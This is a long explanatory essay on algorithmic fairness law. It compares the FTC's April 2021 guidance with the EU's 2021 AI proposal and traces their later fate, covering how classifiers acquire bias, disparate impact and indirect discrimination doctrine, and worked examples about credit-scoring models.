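# Algorithmic fairness as a duty of firms that deploy machine-learning decisions: the FTC's 2021 guidance and the EU's 2021 AI proposal

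## The two documents of April 2021 and their legal force

Algorithmic fairness is the aim that computer systems should not disadvantage people because of race, sex or a similar trait when making or supporting decisions about them. In one week of April 2021, two authorities treated it as a duty of companies. On 19 April, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, published advice to firms on truth, fairness and equity in their use of AI. On 21 April, the European Commission, which drafts European Union legislation, proposed a regulation on AI. The American text described existing statutes, while the European one was a draft of a new law.

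Both documents bear on cases like this one. A bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model rates an applicant as unlikely to repay, and the bank refuses her a loan. Later, the model is found to underrate people from her ethnic group, who repay more often than their scores predict. The bank may be unable to look inside the model, and the software company never dealt with the applicant or made a decision about her. Who is accountable for the bias in the refusal?

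### How a classifier acquires bias

The model in this case is a classifier, which uses data about people to sort them into categories, "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Its developer starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds facts known at the time of the application, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then searches for a formula that turns the facts into a score and fits the known outcomes as closely as possible. The formula estimates a new applicant's chance of default, and the bank picks a cut-off. If the cut-off is 8%, the bank refuses an applicant with an estimate of 9%.

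A machine-learning model can be biased even if nobody writes a rule about ethnicity or sex. One reason is that its training records come from earlier human decisions. A bank learns only whether the people it lent to repay, so if its loan officers used to reject sound applicants from one district, its records don't show that those applicants would have repaid. In hiring the link is more direct, because the outcome in the records is often a recruiter's own past choice. In 2017, Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening model that disproportionately screened out women, as the campaign group Free Press notes in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Amazon had trained the model on past applicants' résumés, most of which came from men.

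Data can also be unrepresentative. The FTC staff warned that a data set lacking information on particular populations may give results that are unfair to legally protected groups. A low overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 95% of the records come from group A and 5% from group B, and the model misjudges 5% of A and 30% of B. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, so a developer who checks only that figure could miss the much higher error rate for group B.

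Deleting the column for race or sex does not solve the problem, because other facts act as stand-ins. In a segregated city, a postcode carries much of the same information as race, and the training procedure will use it if it helps to fit the outcomes. What the model predicts can also be a stand-in. The FTC staff cited a health-care algorithm in which researchers had found racial bias. Hospitals used it to pick out patients who needed extra care, but it predicted the cost of their treatment. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier than they were. The independent researchers found the fault only because a large academic hospital had given them its data.

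A classifier can become biased by any of these routes without anyone intending it. A law that covers only intentional discrimination will therefore miss many biased classifiers, and much of the later dispute in the United States is about this gap.

### Provider and deployer

In the loan case, EU law calls the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system to make or support decisions. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it is both. The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", and the final law changed the term. The FTC staff instead addressed "developers and users of AI" together and told both that the same three statutes applied to them.

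### The FTC staff post

The American document is a short post on the FTC's business blog, "Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI". According to the law firm K&L Gates (2021), Elisa Jillson of the FTC's staff wrote it. Another law firm, Hunton, described the post as building on the FTC's April 2020 guidance on AI and algorithms. In that guidance Andrew Smith, then head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, urged firms to be open about their use of algorithms, explain their decisions to consumers and make sure those decisions were fair. Jillson's post gave discrimination much more emphasis and advised firms to test algorithms for it before use and periodically afterwards.

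The post created no new law. A notice beneath it describes the blog's purpose as informing readers about the agency's activity and helping them to avoid fraud and bad business practices. A firm that ignored the advice broke no rule by doing so. To act against the firm, the FTC had to show a violation of a statute, and Jillson listed three:

- Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.
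- The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies in certain circumstances where a firm uses an algorithm to deny someone a job, housing, credit or insurance.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids credit discrimination on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance.

The agency behind the advice could sue. Jillson told firms to hold themselves accountable "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you". An FTC order can stop a practice and even make a company delete a model. But on 22 April 2021, three days after the post appeared, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money for consumers under the provision it mainly used to sue in federal court. K&L Gates still advised clients to take the guidance seriously, because the FTC could obtain injunctions and a defendant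 would face bad publicity and high legal costs.

The post has limited reach in the loan case because the FTC could not pursue the bank that refused the loan. The FTC Act exempts banks from the agency's authority under Section 5, and other regulators, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), enforce ECOA against them. The FTC could pursue the software company, or a car dealer or online lender that was not a bank. Section 5 is a law about commerce, so it also does not cover a court or police force that uses a classifier.

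### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (COM(2021) 206) was a draft law and a much longer text. Its ideas came from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts appointed by the Commission had published in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", that organisations could choose whether to follow. The Commission turned much of this into draft legal requirements for high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the proposal listed as dangerous to safety or fundamental rights, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy.

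According to the European Parliament's summary, the draft's aims included better enforcement of existing law on fundamental rights and a single market for lawful and trustworthy AI. The Commission did not present it as a new law against discrimination, and EU and national law already forbade lenders to discriminate by ethnic origin. The proposal added duties that providers would have to meet while building a system and deployers while running it, so that a regulator would not have to wait for a victim to come forward.

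The European Commission's proposal had no legal force on 21 April 2021. The Commission can propose a regulation, but the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve it, and they usually amend it first. Once approved, a regulation applies directly in every member state from the date it sets, whereas a directive requires each state to write its own law to a common end. For the gravest breaches, the proposal would have let authorities fine offenders up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It covered public bodies as well as firms, including firms outside the EU that sold their systems there.

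In the spring of 2021, firms in the United States had advice about laws already in force, while the detailed duties proposed for firms in Europe might never become law.

### From proposal to law, and the delay to December 2027

The proposed duties became law in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, after Parliament and the Council agreed on an amended text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have begun in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley's account of the later changes. The main requirements for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026.

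In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a wider programme to simplify EU rules, and Parliament and the Council agreed. The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts or medical devices. Credit scoring is in the first group. So are systems for employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which also warns organisations against reading the change as a general pause. The omnibus also banned AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent.

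Accounts of the omnibus give different dates for its adoption, because each stage of the procedure has its own:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Parliament votes for the agreed text |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July | Date in the regulation's title |
| 24 July | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July | Entry into force |

The first date comes from the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) and the second from the voting record of the Council of the EU (2026). Writers who date the omnibus's adoption to 8 July are using the date in its title, which by convention is the day the presidents of the two institutions sign. The Council's vote on 29 June was the last that the procedure required, so 29 June is the most defensible date of adoption. The law took effect six days before the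 original deadline.

Because of the delay, neither the bank nor the software company has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. The refused applicant can still rely on the older law against discrimination if she can find out enough about the model to invoke that law.

### The FTC's change of direction

The FTC did not repeal the American post, and did not need to. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Andrew Ferguson chairman of the FTC. According to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*, by March the agency's business blog had no posts dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025. More than 300 posts had been removed. Gizmodo attributed most of them to the period when Lina Khan led the agency, and reported that the FTC removed more posts on AI later that year. Jillson's post was published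 two months before Khan took over, but its date falls inside the gap. The press reports name other posts but not this one, so its deletion is inferred from the dates, though the inference is strong. Stored copies of the text survive. The April 2020 guidance predates the gap.

Taking down a blog post removes a signal to companies, though it does not change any statute. An unnamed current or former FTC official quoted by Engadget called the message to industry about compliance "in some ways the most important part of enforcement action".

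The legal position changed in steps. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which applies when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In July 2025 the FTC's commissioners dropped a credit-discrimination charge against a car dealer, Asbury Automotive, because they had no evidence of intentional discrimination. In July 2026 the FTC invited comments on a proposed statement under which some undisclosed corrections to AI outputs would count as deception. On 7 August 2026 it issued the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

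In it, the commissioners promise to bring no more disparate-impact claims under any law, and no discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. This contradicts Jillson's 2021 post, which gave the sale or use of racially biased algorithms as an example of what Section 5 prohibits. The FTC reports that the vote was 2–0. It also agreed to loosen some obligations in earlier settlements with car dealers. It will still use ECOA to pursue lenders that discriminate on purpose. The CFPB, which matters more to a bank, had already adopted the same reading of ECOA in an April 2026 rule.

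The president dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Only two Republicans remained to vote on the new position. Their statement has no more legal force than the post it contradicts, and they concede in its first footnote that it "does not operate to bind the FTC or the public". A later majority could reverse it as easily as this one reversed Jillson's post. American Banker also points out that neither an agency nor a president can repeal a statute, and that disparate impact remains written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work. The law on credit is less certain. Some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, which the commissioners acknowledge, but they argue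 that those courts never examined the statute's wording properly. ECOA also lets a refused applicant sue the lender, and the judge does not have to follow the FTC's view.

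## What counts as discrimination in US and EU law

A refused loan applicant can sue only if the law counts her treatment as discrimination. The FTC's guidance and the EU's AI proposal, both published in April 2021, do not define discrimination and rely on older law for its meaning.

In the FTC post, which RTInsights' *AI Bias* reprints in part, Jillson told firms to make sure an algorithm does not discriminate on the basis of "race, gender, or other protected class". A protected class is a group that a statute protects, and these groups differ between statutes. ECOA covers marital status, for example, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does not. Jillson evidently meant to include unintended discrimination, though she did not say so. Her headings included "Watch out for discriminatory outcomes", according to EPIC's *FTC* (2021), and nobody had designed the health-care algorithm in her example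 to disadvantage Black patients.

The Commission's phrase, "discrimination prohibited by Union law", appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the recital, high-quality data should keep a high-risk system from becoming a source of such discrimination. The phrase refers to four directives on equal treatment and to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If no EU law prohibits lenders from discriminating on a particular ground, the recital does not prohibit it either.

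### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. It requires intent, though not hostility. An employer who feeds applicants' sex into a hiring model because it improves the predictions has still treated women and men differently on purpose. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024) write in *Fairness in AI* that a worker can prove causation under Title VII by showing either that the characteristic was a "motivating factor" in the decision or that the decision would have been different without it.

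Few employers admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts let workers prove it by inference. The employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the worker tries to show that it is a pretext. An employer that uses a classifier can cite the worker's low score as its reason. The worker will struggle to show that anyone chose the model to exclude her.

Disparate impact needs no intent. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. In that state 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, and the company had no evidence that either requirement measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that the requirements broke Title VII, whatever the company had intended. Congress amended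 the statute in 1991, and it now sets out the proof in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

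At the first step, the plaintiff has to name the practice that caused the harm. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, as may happen with an opaque model, the 1991 text allows her to treat the whole process as one practice. The second step can be harder for employers than it looks, because a model that predicts very accurately which applicants a company's recruiters would have picked may still be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

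Lenders used to face a similar test under Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) traces the test to 1977. A neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful, unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate. A lender could probably keep the minimum if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

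### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not say how large a disparity must be to show disparate impact. The best-known figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies would generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, below the 80% threshold.

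The rule guides enforcement and does not define discrimination. The agencies said in 1979 that they used it to focus on serious discrepancies, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and the employer interviews 4 of the men and 3 of the women. The ratio is again 0.75, but interviewing one more woman would close the gap. Now suppose 10,000 of each apply and the rates are 50% for men and 45% for women. The ratio is 0.90, above the rule's threshold, but chance would almost never produce such a difference, and a court could find a disparate impact.

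Under US law, an employer can be liable for an unbalanced first stage of selection even if the final result is balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed the state's written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. Connecticut then chose enough of the remaining Black candidates to promote 23% of all Black candidates, compared with 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these final rates were no defence against claims by candidates who had failed the test. An employer that screens applicants with a classifier therefore cannot rely on its recruiters evening out the numbers later as a defence.

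### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. This describes Title VII poorly, since Duke Power lost because it had no evidence that its requirements measured ability, and an employer with good evidence gets past the second step.

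According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order lowered the priority of such cases and also had the administration review pending investigations, lawsuits and court-approved settlements that relied on disparate impact. It told the attorney general to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules in December 2025, a change that affects police forces and courts with federal grants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided in September 2025 to close workers' complaints that rested on disparate impact. The National Association of Realtors notes that the president also asked the attorney general whether federal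 authority overrides state disparate-impact laws.

For lenders, the main change is the CFPB's revision of Regulation B, which the bureau published on 22 April 2026 and which took effect on 21 July. Under the new section 1002.6(a), ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" (the effects test is the regulation's name for disparate impact). A new official comment confirms that lenders still may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. The bureau also deleted a comment's warning that neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could be open to challenge, but kept its statement that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively".

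The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where a statute refers to an action's consequences as well as its motive. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics.

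Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some pointed to *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB gives the report little weight compared with ECOA's text.

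The CFPB has a respectable argument from the statute's text, but it goes against almost fifty years of practice. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two appeals courts accepted such claims in the 1980s with little discussion, though one of those judgments was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that ECOA allows them.

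Several commenters said that disparate impact matters especially for AI-driven credit models, because intent is hard to prove with them. The CFPB replied that such liability may burden the developers and users of AI and make it harder to use AI to expand credit. It also said that the statute's limits were for Congress to decide.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not seek a preliminary injunction to keep the old rule in place, and the parties will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, the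 new rule applies to lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

Much of the law remains in force despite this retreat. Rejected workers can still sue on their own under Title VII, and the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student-loan company Earnest, after alleging that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

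A private claim under ECOA is now much weaker. The statute protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A bank that refused the applicant after 21 July 2026 would probably rely on this provision. She could then lose a disparate-impact claim even if the judge thought the bureau had misread the statute.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

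EU law makes a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination occurs when a firm treats someone less favourably, on a protected ground, than it treats or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The claimant does not have to prove a motive, and a sound statistical reason does not excuse the treatment. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to charge women and men different premiums. By the same logic, a bank cannot defend using sex in a scoring model by showing that it improves accuracy.

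Indirect discrimination concerns an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put people in a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer who bases new workers' pay on their past salaries. The rule doesn't refer to sex, but in an industry with a gender pay gap it reproduces the gap in the new workers' pay.

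The firm can justify such a practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Lawyers call this the proportionality test. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim for a bank. A scoring model is an appropriate means if it predicts repayment, and a necessary one only if no other method would serve the aim as well with less disadvantage to the group.

Under the directives, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The firm must then prove that there was none, or that its practice was justified. In the third step of Title VII, by contrast, the worker has to find a better alternative. A European bank must be ready to show that no less harmful model would have served the same purpose.

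The directives set no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the Court of Justice has declined to set one. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) it considered a British law under which workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it. It added that a smaller gap could still be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period, and left the assessment to the British courts. The House of Lords then found that the gap had been large and lasting enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

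Later directives replaced the comparison of percentages with the broader idea of a particular disadvantage. The Court explained the phrase in *CHEZ* (2015), a case about an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The company usually hung its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in a mainly Roma district it put them at six or seven metres, out of customers' reach, because of past tampering. The Court held that the claimant has to show that the practice disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin in particular, but that the disadvantage need not be serious or obvious.

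An applicant rejected by a classifier may find it difficult to establish even a presumption of discrimination without the firm's data. The applicant in *Meister* (2012) was in much the same position. A company had rejected her twice without explanation, and she wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could consider a complete refusal to disclose it when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

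### Which characteristics the law protects

The protected characteristics depend on the kind of decision as well as the jurisdiction. The table covers the main US federal statutes and the four EU directives. National and state laws often protect additional characteristics.

| Characteristic | US lending (ECOA) | US hiring (Title VII and related acts) | EU lending | EU hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
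| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes (2004/113) | Yes (2006/54) |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2000/78) |
| Age | Yes, but sound scoring systems may use it | From age 40 | No | Yes (2000/78) |
| Disability | No | Yes | No | Yes (2000/78) |
| Sexual orientation | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes (2000/78) |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No | No |
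| Income from public assistance | Yes | No | No | No |

For home loans, the Fair Housing Act adds disability and having children to the traits protected under US law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lets some scoring systems use age, but the lender may not count old age against an applicant.

The blanks for European lending exist because Directive 2000/78 applies only to work. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to goods and services, but the proposal needed every member state's agreement and stalled in the Council. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills part of the gap. It requires member states, from 20 November 2026, to stop lenders from discriminating on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, including those in the 2008 proposal. It does not cover mortgages, however, and it permits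 different conditions where objective criteria justify them. It also does not define direct and indirect discrimination as the four directives do. The Commission wrote its AI proposal in 2021, before this directive, so the proposal's phrase about discrimination prohibited by EU law covered much less of lending than of hiring at the time.

### A model that uses postcode

Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on postcode, and most people in the low-scoring districts belong to one ethnic minority. If the bank chose postcode to keep that minority out, it has committed disparate treatment under US law, as the revised Regulation B confirms. More often, the bank has no such purpose, and the applicant needs a disparate-impact claim. She can still bring one over a mortgage, but for a car loan she would probably have to rely on state law. Illinois has gone further for employers. Since January 2026,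 its human rights law has forbidden them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in hiring.

In the EU, the meters in Dupnitsa are a close parallel, because there too a company treated a whole district according to an average. The claimant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court allowed her to claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. The bank would have to justify its use of postcodes as necessary. If it could predict repayment equally well from the applicant's own payment record, its defence should fail. If leaving out postcodes raised the model's error rate from 10% to 10.5%, the outcome is much less certain, because neither the directives nor the Court has fixed how much accuracy a firm must give up.

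A claim can also fail because a proxy is too weakly linked to a protected trait. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car buyer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity, as it did with all customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The Court found no discrimination by ethnic origin because a country of birth did not by itself reveal a person's ethnic group, and the rule did not single out any particular group for disadvantage. A claim that a model disadvantages "foreigners" could therefore fail where a claim naming a specific ethnic group would succeed.

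### A model less accurate for a small group

The tests for discrimination were designed for unequal results, but a model can make mistakes at different rates for two groups without producing unequal results. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80% of each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved | 760 of 800 | 64 of 80 |
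| Would not repay: approved | 40 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| All applicants: approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The selection-rate ratio is 1, so the model satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet the bank refuses 20% of the creditworthy people in group B and only 5% of those in group A. In group B, the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

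Neither Title VII nor the directives mention error rates. A claimant would have to persuade the court to compare only the applicants who would have repaid. Their approval rates are 80% and 95%, a ratio of 0.84, which is still above four-fifths, although a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance even in so small a group. Her stronger argument would be against the bank's justification. The bank can hardly argue that a model is necessary for judging group B when its scores contain no information about who in group B will repay. The European test is somewhat better for her because it has no numerical threshold and the bank must prove that the model is an appropriate means. Under either US or EU law, she would need to know which applicants would have repaid, and the bank never learns that about the people it refused.

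### A disadvantage to a group that no statute names

A classifier can also give lower scores to people who share a trait that legislators did not anticipate, such as owning an old phone or applying late at night. If the trait has no link to a protected characteristic, US and EU discrimination law usually does not protect them. If owners of old phones are mostly elderly, they may have a claim based on age, provided the law covers age for that decision. The Commission warned in a recital of its 2021 proposal that credit scoring could create new forms of discriminatory impact, but a recital cannot prohibit anything by itself.

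A hiring model might disadvantage people with a particular combination of characteristics, for example by rejecting most Black women while treating white women and Black men fairly. A US appeals court accepted in 1980 that an employer can discriminate against Black women as a distinct group. The Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Parris* (2016). A pension scheme had refused a survivor's pension to a gay man's partner because the two had not formed their partnership before he turned 60, although Irish law gave them no way to do so at the time. The Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age alone, and held that combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination.

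National law can protect characteristics that the EU directives do not list. Finnish law, for example, covers language and other personal characteristics. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal ruled against a credit company that had scored a man by his sex, age, native language and place of residence without looking at his own finances.

### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

Many of the ways a firm can correct a biased classifier use the protected characteristic. A developer might raise one group's scores, or train the model to approve two groups at equal rates. Such corrections are unequal treatment on their face, so some legal scholars have classed them as positive action, the EU term for measures that compensate a disadvantaged group. If they are right, few corrections would be legally safe.

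The Court of Justice allows positive action in hiring only within narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that gave a post to the woman whenever a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were under-represented, because the preference was automatic. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) that let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him justified it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that allowed a university to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. Weerts and colleagues ask how a judge should treat a model that scores a woman 0.90 and a man 0.92. The gap may suggest that he is better qualified, but such scores are less certain than two decimal places suggest. The directives permit member states to allow positive action but do not require them to, and some national laws do not extend it to private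 firms.

Weerts and colleagues argue that treating every correction as positive action is often a category mistake, because it assumes that the data, the model and the decision process were neutral to begin with. If past loan officers wrongly turned down good borrowers from one district, or the model makes more mistakes about a small group, a correction removes an unfair disadvantage without favouring anyone. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reasoned similarly when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act.

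The argument is persuasive for errors of measurement and accuracy. In the example of groups A and B, better data would help the bank find good borrowers in group B, and no applicant has a right to benefit from the bank's ignorance. The argument is weaker where the groups differ in the outcome itself. If 80% of one group and 70% of another would repay, equal approval rates would require the bank to refuse some applicants who are more likely to repay than others it accepts. That looks much more like the rule in *Abrahamsson*. Weerts and colleagues themselves conclude that an intervention resembling a quota would probably fail under existing case law.

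American law is stricter about the method. The 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. The CFPB cites the case to argue that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders into balancing by race. An American employer is therefore safer looking for a less discriminatory model before using one on real applicants than changing their scores afterwards.

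## How the FTC guidance makes a biased algorithm an unfair or deceptive practice

Each American discrimination statute covers particular decisions, such as lending or hiring, and particular groups of people. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most business practices and does not name any protected groups. Jillson nevertheless thought it prohibited racially biased algorithms. If she was right, an online shop or a security company can break federal law by using a biased model even where no discrimination statute applies.

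### The seven recommendations

Jillson set out her guidance under seven headings. Some restate legal duties, while others are suggestions that a firm may lawfully ignore.

1. Start with sound data. The firm looks for populations missing from its data, improves the data or designs the model to allow for the gaps, and limits the model's use if gaps remain. A lender with few records of young borrowers might keep its model away from student loans. Jillson asked firms to "think about ways" of doing this and cited no statute, so it is advice.
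2. Test for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC staff called testing "essential", which sounds like an obligation, but no statute that the agency enforces requires a test. The pressure comes from ECOA. A lender that skips the tests breaks that law only if its model discriminates, but then it may learn of the problem from a regulator.
3. Be open and let outsiders check. The firm could adopt independent standards, publish the results of independent audits, or open its data or source code to inspection. This is advice too, with no statute behind it.
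4. Do not exaggerate what the algorithm can do, including how fair it is. This is an obligation under Section 5's ban on deception. It covers statements to business customers as well as to consumers.
5. Tell the truth about the use of data. This is also an obligation under the ban on deception. Jillson cited Everalbum, a company that trained a face-recognition model on its app users' photos and, according to the FTC, misled them about their control over the feature. The FTC's proposed order made Everalbum delete the model as well as the photos.
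6. Do more good than harm. This is an obligation under Section 5's ban on unfairness. Jillson imagined a model that finds likely buyers for a product by considering race, colour, religion and sex, and so shuts some groups out of the offer.
7. Hold yourself accountable. Jillson repeated her advice on openness here and warned that credit discrimination could bring a complaint under both Section 5 and ECOA. Her example, the car dealer Bronx Honda, had nothing to do with algorithms. The FTC had alleged that a manager there told sales staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers more.

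Jillson cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act as one of three relevant statutes but tied none of her seven recommendations to it. The Act requires companies that compile reports on consumers to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and it requires lenders to tell applicants when they are refused because of such a report. These duties help applicants find mistakes in their own files but would not show them that a model scores their whole ethnic group too low.

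The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, read the post as a guide to what the agency expected. It linked the post to the priorities of Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair of the FTC, who wanted to use consumer protection to promote racial equity. But a firm could ignore the post's advice on data gaps, testing and audits without breaking Section 5, provided that its model did no unjustified harm and its marketing was accurate.

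### The argument from unfairness

The FTC Act has forbidden unfair practices since 1938, but for decades it did not define them. The FTC applied the term more and more broadly in the 1960s and 1970s, until Congress objected. In 1980 the agency published limits on its own power, and in 1994 Congress wrote a version of them into the Act. In Jillson's summary of the resulting test, a practice is unfair if it causes "more harm than good". She then gave the full test, which also depends on whether consumers could have protected themselves.

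With its assumptions spelled out, the argument for treating a biased algorithm as unfair runs as follows:

1. A practice is unfair if it does consumers substantial injury, or probably will, and they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
2. A discriminatory algorithm can cause substantial injury, for example by raising the price people pay or denying them a loan.
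3. The people it harms usually cannot avoid the injury, because they cannot see how the model treats them or what it offers to others.
4. The discrimination may bring consumers and competition too little benefit to outweigh the harm.
5. Section 5 does not exclude injuries that result from discrimination.

It follows that selling or using such an algorithm can be unlawful whether or not a discrimination statute covers the decision.

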